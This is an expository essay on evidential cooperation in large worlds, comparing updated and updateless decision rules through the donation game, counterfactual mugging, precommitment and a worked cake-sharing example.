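# Updateless and updated standpoints in evidential cooperation in large worlds

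## Cooperation between distant agents whose decisions are correlated

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory and ethics that an agent should promote the values of distant agents who decide as it does, because its doing so is evidence that they will promote its values too. These agents can never meet, signal or pay one another. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) develops the idea at length under an earlier name, multiverse-wide superrationality. Someone who accepts the basic argument still has to decide what an agent should treat as known when it evaluates whether to cooperate, and in particular whether it should treat its own values as known.

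### The donation game

Twenty people receive the same letter. Each must answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to the others. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while answering D adds $5 to the player's own. They play once, and each cares only about her own payoff. The letter also says that the organiser picked the players because they think alike about odd problems like this one.

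Suppose that *m* of the other nineteen players cooperate. A player then gets 2*m* dollars if she cooperates and 2*m* + 5 if she defects. Defecting pays $5 more whatever *m* is, so it is the dominant strategy. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. But each player gets only $5 if all twenty defect, compared with $38 if they all cooperate.

The game is based on a real one with somewhat different payoffs, which Hofstadter (1985) describes in *Metamagical Themas*. He wrote to twenty friends, offering them $57 each if everybody cooperated and $19 each if everybody defected. Of the first seven replies he recounts, five were defections, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. Sidney Nagel, who defected and lost sleep over it, reasoned that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does", so he might as well take the other answers as fixed.

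Hofstadter agreed with Nagel that no player affects another, but thought Nagel had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning settles what to answer, everyone who reasons well will give the same answer, so the only outcomes worth comparing are twenty C's and twenty D's. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

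Hofstadter's argument for superrationality rests on a strong premise, that all rational players will reach the same answer. Oesterheld mostly relies on a weaker one, that the players make decisions in similar ways. Similarity comes in degrees, and nobody has to certify that all the players are rational. The weaker premise therefore suits agents spread across a large universe, where no organiser writes to the players to tell them that the others are rational.

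### Causal and evidential decision theory

Nagel and Hofstadter were applying different theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, an agent should pick the act with the best effects. She holds fixed whatever her act cannot influence, including the other nineteen answers, and so she defects. Under evidential decision theory, she should pick the act that would lead her to expect the best outcome if she learned she had chosen it. Her own answer is evidence about how people like her answer, which can make cooperating the better choice.

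Let *p* be the probability that any given other player cooperates given that she does, and *q* the probability that the other player cooperates given that she defects. With nineteen others giving $2 apiece, she expects 38*p* dollars from cooperating and 38*q* + 5 from defecting. She therefore expects more from cooperating if the players are similar enough that *p* − *q* exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. This difference, as she judges it, is the *correlation* between her and the other player. With exact copies of herself it is 1, and she is choosing between $38 and $5. A causal decision theorist can accept the same *p* and *q*, but will say that they measure what her choice is evidence of, not what it would cause. She therefore uses a single probability *r* for both options, so defecting comes out $5 ahead whatever the value of *r*.

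The agent herself has to judge the correlation because it depends on what she knows, and it can shrink or vanish when she learns something new. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents made the same choice every time, an observer would find no correlation in the records, because neither agent's behaviour would ever vary. Someone who does not yet know what such agents do can still learn a great deal about one by watching the other.

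A player can't expect to exploit this correlation by defecting while everyone else cooperates. The others have no reason to single her out as the exception, and each of them can make the same argument for himself. If she defects on the strength of that argument, she has evidence that the other nineteen have done the same, and she can expect about $5.

Oesterheld doubts that negative correlations, where her cooperating makes some agents more likely to defect, are common. On learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates, most people would raise their estimate of how many others do. Negative correlation is also mathematically limited, because three agents cannot all do the opposite of one another. If cooperation is a yes-or-no variable, the average covariance between pairs of agents in a group of *n* can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which approaches zero as the group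 grows.

Philosophers have debated the underlying issue for decades, mostly through Newcomb's problem. A predictor has already put money in a closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, or left it empty if it foresaw that you would also take a second box holding a smaller, certain sum. Taking both boxes is dominant, but taking only the closed box is better news about how much you will get. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) recounts David Lewis's 1979 argument that a prisoner's dilemma, in effect a two-player donation game, is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. José Luis Bermúdez has objected that a player in a strategic game by definition knows nothing of the other's choice, so the required dependence between the two choices is missing. This may be right as a point about definitions, but it has little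 force against the donation game, where the letter supplies the evidence that Bermúdez rules out.

The evidential side is less popular. In a survey published in 2014, which Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

A standard objection to evidential reasoning is that it can reject a helpful act because the act is a sign of something bad. Imagine a gene that makes people want to chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, while gum itself offers some protection. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is the better act whether or not you carry the gene, but it is also evidence that you carry it, because most chewers are carriers. An evidential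 reasoner therefore seems bound to refuse the gum, which looks foolish.

Oesterheld replies first that someone who refuses gum because she has read the study and applied evidential decision theory has a reason the study's subjects lacked, so her choice may not be evidence about her genes. He also argues that the two correlations differ in kind. The gene influences the choice from outside the reasoning, whereas similar players choose alike because they carry out the same reasoning. Under several decision theories that build on this difference, an agent both chews the gum and cooperates with her near-copies. The second reply is more useful for ECL because it means that the case for cooperating does not depend on evidential decision theory. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) likewise counts functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory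 among the views on which this kind of cooperation is rational.

### From twenty players to a large universe

This rarely matters on Earth. People usually know a good deal about one another, so their own choices give them little further evidence about what others will do. Correlations with strangers are also weak.

A weak correlation can be enough to justify cooperating if there are many correlated agents. In a donation game with *n* players, cooperating would have the higher expected payoff once 2(*n* − 1) times the correlation exceeded 5. Twenty players need a correlation of about 0.13, and a million need about 0.0000025. These figures slightly overstate the case, since they assume that one gift reaches everybody. Many physicists think that the universe extends far beyond the part we can observe, perhaps without end. If so, it probably holds a vast number of civilisations that will never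 have any causal contact with ours, and some of their members presumably think about problems like this one much as we do. In Oesterheld's illustration, if an agent's cooperating raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, she can expect ten million more cooperators. The argument still works if these agents are a tiny minority among agents who have never heard of superrationality, because the rest behave the same way whatever she does and so don't affect the comparison between her options.

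In this larger game, agents benefit one another by promoting whatever the others value. Only agents who care what happens in places they will never reach can take part, such as someone who thinks suffering is bad wherever it occurs. Oesterheld imagines such a person in a world with little suffering left to relieve. More work on relieving it would gain her 1 unit by her own values, while the same effort could gain 100 units for agents elsewhere who also care about art, science and happy lives. Another agent, who cares mainly about art, lives in a world that already has plenty of it but also has a lot of misery that she could easily relieve. Each can do much more for the other's values than for her own. If they reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second will help as well.

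Suppose *n* agents make perfectly correlated decisions, and none of them cares either way about what the others value. Each can produce *b* units for her own values, or *c* units for each of *k* others picked at random. If they all serve their own values, each gets *b*. If they all help others, each of the *n* agents benefits any given agent with probability *k*/*n*, so each expects *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc*. Helping is therefore better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. When *k* = 1, an agent should give her own values no priority and serve a stranger's whenever she can do so even slightly more efficiently.

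Oesterheld concedes that the symmetry behind this result is unrealistic. Actual agents differ in what they want and what they can do. Treutlein handles this by giving each agent a *type*, meaning its values together with its circumstances, including what it can do for the values of others. In his model, an agent loses when others of her type work for other types' values, and gains when other types work for hers. Cooperation is good for her only if the gains outweigh the losses, given how common she believes each type to be. If she were certain that everyone shared her type, there would be nothing to trade. Whether the gains outweigh the losses also depends on how strongly agents' decisions are correlated. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) suspects that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those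 who do not.

The calculation also took for granted that an agent can simply add up what she receives from different places. Treutlein calls this additive separability. If *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the actions taken in the *n* places, her utility has the form

*U* = *v*₁(*a*₁) + *v*₂(*a*₂) + … + *v*ₙ(*a*ₙ),

where each term depends only on what the agent in that one place does. Since nothing done in one place can physically disturb another, this is a more natural assumption here than it would be among neighbours. It fits a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being. It does not fit an average utilitarian, for whom the value of one more moderately happy person here depends on how everyone elsewhere is doing. Nor does it fit someone who wants a certain theorem to have at least one proof somewhere and has no use for a second. Treutlein regrets leaving such views out and keeps the assumption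 because it makes the theory much easier. What it buys is considerable: an agent can work out her own part in a joint plan without knowing what anyone else is actually doing.

### One function for all the partners

Agents in different circumstances do not all choose between the same two options, C and D, so they need another description of cooperation. Oesterheld proposes that all *partners*, the agents whose values one has reason to help under ECL, should maximise the same *compromise utility function*, a weighted sum of their individual utility functions. The weighted sum follows from the mild condition that if every partner likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. The weights must be the same for everyone, at least when utilities are additive and the agents can adjust their efforts smoothly, because Treutlein proves that partners with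 different weights miss possible gains. Suppose Ada wants less suffering and Bo wants more art. Ada counts a unit of her own values as worth three of Bo's, and Bo counts the two equally. At the margin, Ada could then give up 1 unit of her own to make 3 for Bo, while Bo could give up 2 of his own to make 2 for Ada, and both would end up 1 unit ahead. Choosing the weights is harder. Oesterheld's leading suggestion is to give every partner the same *gains from compromise*, meaning how much better an agent expects to do, by its own values, if everyone follows the compromise than if everyone pursues only their own values.

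An agent's expectations depend on what it knows, however, and Ada knows that she is Ada. Suppose that she and Bo reason in exactly the same way, but Ada can produce 10 units for Bo for each unit she gives up, while Bo can do nothing useful for her. With equal weights, the compromise has Ada give one unit and Bo give nothing, so she loses 1 and he gains 10. Given her actual values and position, Ada should refuse. If she had considered the same arrangement while giving herself an even chance of being either of them, she would have expected to gain 4.5 units (if units of suffering relieved and of art created can be compared at all), and she would have agreed.

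Treutlein's model uses the *updated* standpoint, in which agents work out their prospects after taking their own type into account. He chose it because it lets agents of different types hold different beliefs, and he leaves open whether they ought to reason this way in principle. From the alternative, the *updateless* standpoint, an agent chooses as if from an earlier or hypothetical state of knowledge and then sticks to the choice. Ada, for example, would ask what she would have agreed to before taking her own values into account, rather than what is best given those values.

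## Choosing a policy as if from an earlier state of knowledge

Let *o* stand for everything an agent has learned. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it held, or would have held, before learning *o*, and its *posterior* is what the prior becomes once it takes *o* into account. A *policy* π is a plan with an entry for each thing the agent might have learned, and π(*o*) is the entry for *o*. An evidential reasoner can then follow either of two rules:

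- Updated rule: choose the act *a* with the highest expected utility given what you know, E[*U* | *o*, I do *a*].
- Updateless rule: choose the policy π with the highest expected utility under the prior, E[*U* | my policy is π], and then do π(*o*).

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, draws the line in the same place.

The updateless rule goes back to a forum post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which set out what later became known as updateless decision theory. Dai's first version used the prior but still chose one act at a time, which can lead to bad choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with two buttons. An agent presses red or green, forgets having done so, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red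 twice and nothing for pressing one of each. Suppose it treats its other choice as independent of this one and thinks the other is 80% likely to be red. Pressing red then has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2, so it presses red. An agent that compares whole policies presses green both times.

Dai later changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the revised theory as a procedure. Before receiving any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and selects the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up its output in that mapping.

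### An updateless agent still learns

An updateless agent still uses new information, despite the name, because its policy specifies how to respond to what it learns. Oesterheld gives the example of biting into an apple that tastes foul. Anyone choosing a policy before the first bite would choose to throw the apple away if it tasted foul and keep eating if it tasted good.

Dai makes the same point with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. An agent draws them one by one and, before each draw, states the probability that the next ball is red. It wants the best average score under a rule that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. An agent that updated its probabilities after every draw would give the same answers.

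To see why the rules so often agree, split the value of a policy into the contributions of the different things the agent might learn:

E[*U* | π] = Σₒ P(*o* | π) × E[*U* | π, *o*].

Suppose the choice of policy doesn't affect the probability of any *o*, and what the agent would do on learning *o* matters only when it learns *o*. Each term then depends on a single entry of the policy, so the agent can maximise the terms one at a time. Maximising the term for *o* is what the updated rule requires once the agent has learned *o*. The two rules can therefore require different actions only when what the agent would do in one situation affects another.

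### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009) describes such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people reliably and never lies, has tossed a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You hear about the game only after the toss, and the coin has landed tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying just costs you $100. Nesov also rules out some other reasons to pay by stipulating that Omega will never come back and that, if physics gives the world many branches, the coin landed tails in nearly all of them, so few versions of you receive the prize.

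On the updated rule, causal and evidential reasoners both refuse to pay. An evidential reasoner already knows the result of the toss, unlike the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem, so paying gives it no evidence of a better outcome. An updateless agent pays, and Omega need not be infallible for this to be the better policy. If Omega predicts you correctly with probability *p*, whatever your policy is, paying has the higher expected value when 5,000*p* − 50 exceeds 5,000(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.505.

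However, a different prior can reverse the updateless verdict. One reader answered Nesov by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose your prior gives probability *q* to meeting No-mega and 1 − *q* to meeting Omega. Refusing is then worth 10,000*q* and paying is worth 4,950(1 − *q*), so you should pay only if *q* is below about a third. An updateless agent still uses that *q* after she meets Omega, so anyone who recommends the updateless rule has to say which prior to use.

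How much weight you should give to evidence also depends on the predictor. Demski and colleagues consider a version with stakes of $10 and $100, in which Omega's coin has an unknown bias and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Omega lets you watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. Suppose Omega rewards you according to what you would have done after seeing those same tosses. The best policy is then to estimate the bias from them and pay unless the probability of the losing side is above 10/11. Now suppose Omega instead considers what you would have done after every possible run of practice tosses, weighted by how likely each run was. The best policy is then to pay regardless of what the tosses showed.

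Information can also be harmful in cooperation between similar agents. Oesterheld adds to the twenty-player donation game a postal worker who has read players' postcards for years and can predict their answers almost perfectly. As one player hands in her C, he tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect, and gives her card back in case she wants to change it. Her own choice is no longer useful evidence about the others. Cooperating would get her $2 and defecting $7, so she switches to D. The others have heard much the same from him and reacted the same way, which is why his prediction is right. If they had all followed a policy of cooperating whatever he told them, he could not truthfully have predicted defection, and each of them would have received $38.

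### The argument from precommitment

*Precommitment* means binding oneself now to a later act that one may not want to perform when the time comes. Oesterheld's main argument for updatelessness starts from someone who hears about Omega's game before she knows how the coin landed. She should bind herself to pay if she can, because doing so is worth $4,950 to her. An evidential reasoner should bind herself even if Omega has already tossed the coin and made its prediction. As long as she doesn't know the result of the toss, her commitment to pay is good evidence that Omega predicted she would.

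She can't prepare a separate commitment for every strange game she might meet, but she can make a general commitment to do, in any situation, what she would now want to have committed herself to doing there. This usually doesn't change what she does, as with the apple, but it does in counterfactual mugging and the postal worker's game. Once she has made this commitment, she in effect follows the updateless rule, using what she believed when she made it as her prior.

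The remaining step removes the need for an actual commitment. According to Oesterheld, someone who had reasoned correctly about decision theory all along, including about whether to modify herself, would have adopted the general commitment before she received the information. She would therefore pay Omega even without having prepared for this particular game. Nesov's version of the case depends on this step because the agent has no chance to commit beforehand.

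I think this last step is much weaker than the others. The earlier steps give an evidential reasoner a good reason to become updateless about what she has yet to learn, but they do not show that she should act on a commitment she never made. Someone who had never heard of such games before Omega appeared may have made no mistake by not preparing for them, and it is not obvious why she should now act as if she had prepared. The argument is even harder to apply to values she has always had, because there may never have been a time when she could have committed herself without knowing them.

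DiGiovanni rejects the last step on principle. He argues that an agent chooses among the acts still open to it, and that a commitment matters because it removes some of them. Someone who can commit in advance should do so. But someone "born into" the problem after the coin has landed has no commitment to honour, and the world where it landed heads does not exist. DiGiovanni grants that he cannot refute someone who holds as a basic principle that decisions should be best from the prior standpoint, but such a person no longer needs the argument from precommitment.

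### Why causal commitments do not reach distant civilisations

Causal decision theorists can accept a limited form of the argument. Oesterheld imagines that Omega tells a causal decision theorist one morning that she will play the donation game tomorrow, for a thousand times the usual stakes, against copies of herself that it will make tonight. It also leaves her a book on how to commit herself to any action by self-hypnosis. By tomorrow she will have no causal influence on the copies, so unless she commits herself beforehand, she and all her copies will defect. Today she can still influence them, because Omega will copy any change she makes to her own character. If she hypnotises herself into cooperating, each player gets $38,000 instead of $5,000.

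A causal decision theorist can make this commitment general too, but only for copies and predictions that will be made from later versions of her. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows this limit with a Newcomb predictor who filled the boxes before the player was born. Even if she can bind herself whenever she likes, she cannot affect that prediction, so she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

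This limit excludes distant civilisations. Nobody made their inhabitants by copying a future version of us, and nothing we commit to now will affect what they do, so the causal argument for precommitment gives no reason to cooperate with them. Oesterheld allows one partial exception, for the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world continually divides into branches. A commitment made now could influence the agent's successors in many later branches. This supports a weaker form of cooperation among those successors, but not with agents who don't share their past.

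An evidential reasoner can have reason to adopt a cooperative policy even towards civilisations that are already beyond her influence, because her decision to bind herself is evidence about similar agents whether or not it can affect them.

### Defending the policy without the commitment

Meacham defends a policy-based rule without appealing to any past commitment. He is replying to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many ever smaller pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever else she does, accepting one more piece makes her slightly better off, so she accepts them all and ends up at −9. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that Eve is perfectly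 rational and merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself to stop.

Meacham finds this unconvincing because a case in which Eve can bind herself is a different case. That she would have done well there is no defence of a rule that leads her to disaster here, especially if some other rule would not. (I think the same consideration also counts against the last step of the precommitment argument, since what someone would have done with an earlier chance to commit does not settle what she should do without one.)

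The rule he offers as an example is *cohesive decision theory*. It ranks complete strategies by their expected utility under the agent's initial probabilities, and tells the agent to perform whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation. In symbols, the value of a strategy *S* is

CoEU(*S*) = Σᵢ *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *S*) × *iu*(*w*ᵢ),

where the *w*ᵢ are the possible worlds, *iu* gives their initial utilities, and *ic*(*w*ᵢ : *S*) is the initial probability of *w*ᵢ on the supposition that the agent follows *S*. The agent needs no willpower and no plan made in the past. She simply asks which strategy would have been best, as she might ask which act is best now.

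A natural objection is that she should do what seems reasonable by her current probabilities. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" already means maximising expected utility by those probabilities. He thinks we should instead judge a decision rule by whether its verdicts are plausible across cases. This seems to me a fair reply, but his defence then depends on intuitions about cases, and not all of them favour his rule. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an evidential follower of the rule takes only one box even though she can see the thousand dollars in the other, though people who follow the rule do tend to find a million dollars in the box they take. Under the rule, an alcoholic should also go to a bar she enjoys, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to drink once she is there.

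It is also unclear what the initial probabilities are. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the ones an agent happened to start life with. He prefers something like the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence, though philosophers disagree about whether these would be the same for everyone. He gives a second version of the rule that averages over what she now thinks her initial probabilities might have been, and uses her current utilities instead of her initial ones. This lets her set aside what she has learned about the world while keeping her current values. The option is important for ECL because an agent's values help determine what she can gain from cooperating.

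Meacham briefly extends the idea from one person at different times to different people. A "global" strategy assigns a strategy to every possible agent, and each agent does her part in the best global strategy. This looks close to what ECL needs, but his formula contains a single utility function, so it leaves open how agents with different values should share the gains.

An agent might behave similarly for other reasons. Demski and colleagues compare updatelessness to a utilitarian concern for all one's possible selves, on which the self who pays Omega gives up a little so that another can gain a lot. This will appeal only to people who care about selves that might have existed. Oesterheld notes that an agent who is unsure who or where she is can sometimes reach the same act through ordinary causal or evidential reasoning. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating you, for instance, you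 might be the simulation, and then your answer could help win the $10,000. He regards several other proposals as complicated and not well established, so he relies on precommitment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents the same choices as cooperation with one's past self. On that view, you could pay Omega out of something like loyalty while accepting that you should refuse according to ordinary decision theory.

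### Whether an updateless agent would want to change

Before it learns how the coin landed, an updated agent that expects to meet Omega has a motive to change how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues ask when an updateless agent would have no such motive. Their interest comes partly from AI safety, since a safeguard is of limited use if the AI system would want to remove it.

Demski and colleagues start with an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. Some policies include acts by which the agent rewrites its later behaviour, but for each of these, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, so no self-modifying policy can be strictly better than every policy without self-modification. They find this result unsatisfying because one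 calculation fixes everything in advance and the agent never has to trust a later decision. Real agents have to do new thinking when they meet new situations.

Another theorem therefore covers an agent that applies the prior to one act at a time and does not know exactly what it will do later, only that its later acts will come from the same decision rule. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself either, but they need more assumptions. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation and may not set off further modifications. It must also be worth exactly as much as taking the same outward action without self-modifying and then giving the new response anyway. The agent must know its own decision rule and must not expect coordination failures like the one with the red and green buttons. Before it knows which later act will be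 best, it must also value that act at least as highly as it would if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they acknowledge that the assumption is strong. They only sketch the proofs of their theorems.

The theorems support the updateless rule in one respect. Meacham counts it in favour of a decision rule if an agent who follows it would also recommend it, and on these assumptions an updateless agent has no reason to replace its rule. But the agent judges possible changes by its own prior. An agent with a foolish prior could also see no reason to change, so we cannot use stability to decide which prior to adopt. Stability also does not show that someone who has already updated on a piece of information ought to go back and choose as if she had not.

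### Evidential reasoning and updatelessness are separate

An agent's attitude to correlations and its attitude to what it has learned are independent choices. Meacham states cohesive decision theory in both a causal and an evidential form, and standard decision theory has the same two forms. This makes four combinations:

| | Cooperates with similar agents it cannot influence? | Pays Omega after tails? |
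|---|---|---|
| Causal, updated | No | No |
| Causal, updateless | No | Yes, if its policy can influence the prediction |
| Evidential, updated | Yes, if the correlation is strong enough | No |
| Evidential, updateless | Yes, if the correlation is strong enough | Yes |

The table assumes that no past commitment binds the agent and that no postal worker has told it what the others will do.

ECL therefore does not need updatelessness. An agent that knows its own type can still cooperate whenever its decision is good enough evidence that others will help it in return. But updatelessness can change whom an agent has reason to help. If Ada and Bo are the only partners and Bo can do nothing for Ada, even a perfect correlation between their decisions gives her no reason to help him unless she also chooses as though she might have been Bo.

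## A worked case: sharing cake before and after the flavour is known

The choice of standpoint also matters for agents who, unlike Ada and Bo, can help each other and will cooperate either way. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game he calls the remote-controlled cake maker.

### The game and its payoffs

Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. If *s* and *v* are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake that an agent receives, their utilities are

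*u*₁ = 2*s*₁ + *v*₁ and *u*₂ = *s*₂ + 2*v*₂.

On day one, neither agent has any cake. Both know that on day two each will get two buttons for a distant machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't yet know which flavour. The first button sends 1 unit of cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other agent. Each agent can press only one button. They cannot communicate, but their reasoning about cooperation is perfectly correlated. On day two, when they get the buttons, they learn that the machine makes vanilla.

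Oesterheld doesn't work out the payoffs. The figures here assume that each flavour is equally likely on day one. Without a compromise, each agent sends itself 1 unit of cake, which is worth 2 if it is the agent's favourite flavour and 1 if it isn't, or 1.5 on average. If each sends cake to the other, each gets 1.2 units, worth 1.8 on average. They do even better if all the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour. With a strawberry machine, agent 1 then sends itself 1 unit and receives 1.2 from agent 2, for a total utility of 4.4. With a vanilla machine, agent 1 gets nothing. Its average is therefore 2.2, and so is agent 2's.

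| | Vanilla: agent 1 | Vanilla: agent 2 | Strawberry: agent 1 | Strawberry: agent 2 | Each agent's expected utility on day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise: each keeps its cake | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Swap: each sends cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Day-one plan: all cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

With a vanilla machine, agent 1 sends its cake away under both the swap and the day-one plan. Agent 2 sends cake only in the swap, where it gives up cake worth 2 to itself so that agent 1 can have cake worth 1.2. With a strawberry machine the roles are reversed. An agent who doesn't know the flavour would forgo the 1.2 in one case to keep the 2 in the other, so the day-one plan is worth 0.4 more. In general, if agents like their favourite flavour *k* times as much as the other and can send each other *m* units, the day-one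 plan beats the swap by (*k* − *m*)/2.

Once agent 1 knows that the machine makes vanilla, the plan it liked best on day one is worth 0 to it, while keeping its cake is worth 1 and swapping is worth 1.2.

Both agents know their own tastes throughout, so the difference between the two days comes entirely from a fact about their circumstances, the cake's flavour. A standpoint that also hid the agents' values from them would go a step further.

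### Equal gains on different days

Each compromise maximises a weighted sum *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂. With a vanilla machine, agent 1 adds *w*₁ to this sum by keeping its cake or 2.4*w*₂ by sending it. Agent 2 adds 2*w*₂ by keeping its cake or 1.2*w*₁ by sending it. If the weights are equal, agent 1 sends and agent 2 keeps, as in the day-one plan. If agent 1's weight is twice agent 2's, both send, which is the swap.

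Oesterheld's requirement that the weights give everyone equal gains from compromise is what he calls Assumption B. In its simplest form, the gain for agent *i* is

E[*u*ᵢ | compromise] − E[*u*ᵢ | no compromise].

The purpose is to make the compromise equally attractive to everyone. Oesterheld contrasts it with a rule that scales each agent's utility to run from 0 to 1 and adds up the results. Under that rule, a millionaire who compromises with a beggar spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return, so she has no reason to take part. The beggar might accept the rule because it favours him, but that would be poor evidence that she will accept it too.

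On day one, equal weights satisfy Assumption B, because each agent expects to gain 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7. On day two, under the same weights, agent 1 loses 1 unit and agent 2 gains 2.4. Oesterheld suggests that it would then be more natural to double agent 1's weight, which leads to the swap. The agents' tastes haven't changed, but the formula contains expectations, which change when the agents learn the flavour.

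The swap gives the agents equal gains only if their utilities are suitably scaled. In the units used so far, agent 1 gains 0.2 and agent 2 gains 0.4, although each gets an extra 0.2 units of cake. Oesterheld derives the double weight from variance normalisation, which rescales the agents' utilities so that they have equal variance across the possible outcomes. He concedes that Assumption B always requires some such comparison between agents, but thinks that a poor choice of comparison does limited harm because everyone still gains something.

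The choice of scale doesn't explain the loss from waiting until day two. Suppose the agents can randomise and agent 1 accepts a deal that leaves it exactly as well off as keeping its cake. Agent 1 then always sends its cake, agent 2 sends cake back with probability 5/6, and their expected utilities are 1 and about 2.73. If they made the same deal for strawberry with the roles reversed, each agent's expected utility on day one would be about 1.87. No agreement that both would accept after learning the flavour can give both more than that, whereas the day-one plan gives each of them 2.2.

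Assumption B has other gaps, which Oesterheld acknowledges. It may be wrong to compare full compromise with no compromise, since an agent deciding whether to take part wants to know what to expect if it declines. An agent whose values are common might also gain nothing by joining, because others are already representing those values. Perhaps gains should therefore be proportional to the resources that each set of values contributes.

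There may also be no weights that satisfy the condition. In another of Oesterheld's games, three players with different tastes already own cakes of two flavours and could all gain by redistributing them. But maximising a weighted sum of their utilities gives each flavour entirely to one player, so at least one player gets no cake, unless the weights make players tie for a flavour, in which case the sum doesn't determine who gets it. Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist mainly where the agents' expected utilities change continuously with the weights.

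### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Economists have long distinguished three stages at which one can evaluate a plan like this. At the *ex ante* stage, no one has learned their type. At the *interim* stage, each person knows her own type but not the others'. At the *ex post* stage, everyone knows everything relevant. A plan is efficient at a given stage if no alternative would make someone better off, as judged at that stage, without making someone else worse off. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which they assess welfare and in whether they allow for people's incentives.

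In the cake game, day one is the ex ante stage and day two is the ex post stage, because by then both agents know the flavour and have nothing else to learn. The swap is efficient ex post because, once the agents know the machine makes vanilla, neither can get more than the swap gives them (1.2 and 2.4 respectively) unless the other gets less. It is inefficient ex ante because both agents expect more from the day-one plan.

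A plan can be efficient for each flavour and still wasteful overall. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) proves that a plan is efficient ex ante exactly when a single set of positive weights supports what it does in every possible state of the world. For ex post efficiency, the weights may differ from state to state. With a vanilla machine, swapping maximises the weighted sum only if agent 1's weight is between about 1.67 and 2.4 times agent 2's. With a strawberry machine, it must be between about 0.42 and 0.6 times. These ranges don't overlap, so no single set of weights supports swapping in both cases.

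The same result applies when the odds are uneven. As long as the agents share the same probabilities and think both flavours possible, some other plan is better for both of them than always swapping. But the odds affect which weights are acceptable. If vanilla had been 75% likely, equal weights would have given agent 1 an expected utility of 1.1 on day one, less than the 1.25 it could expect with no compromise.

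Agents who maximise a fixed weighted sum choose the same buttons whether they decide before or after learning the flavour, because the best buttons for vanilla don't depend on what they would do with strawberry. Agents who equalise their gains may choose differently depending on when they decide. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that any efficient social choice rule that satisfies a certain linearity condition must be utilitarian. He interprets this condition in terms of whether one assesses welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved. An efficient rule that satisfies a weaker concavity condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives may instead be egalitarian.

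The original game has no separate interim stage, but a small change creates one. Each agent gets its own machine, an independent coin toss determines each machine's flavour, and each agent learns only the flavour of its own. If agent 1 has a vanilla machine, the day-one plan has it send its cake away for an even chance of receiving 1.2 units of strawberry. It expects 1.2 under the plan, compared with 1 from keeping its cake, so it still has a reason to cooperate. If its machine makes strawberry, it expects 3.2 under the plan and 2 without it. Agent 1 would expect to do worse under the plan only if it had a vanilla machine and learned that agent 2 had one too.

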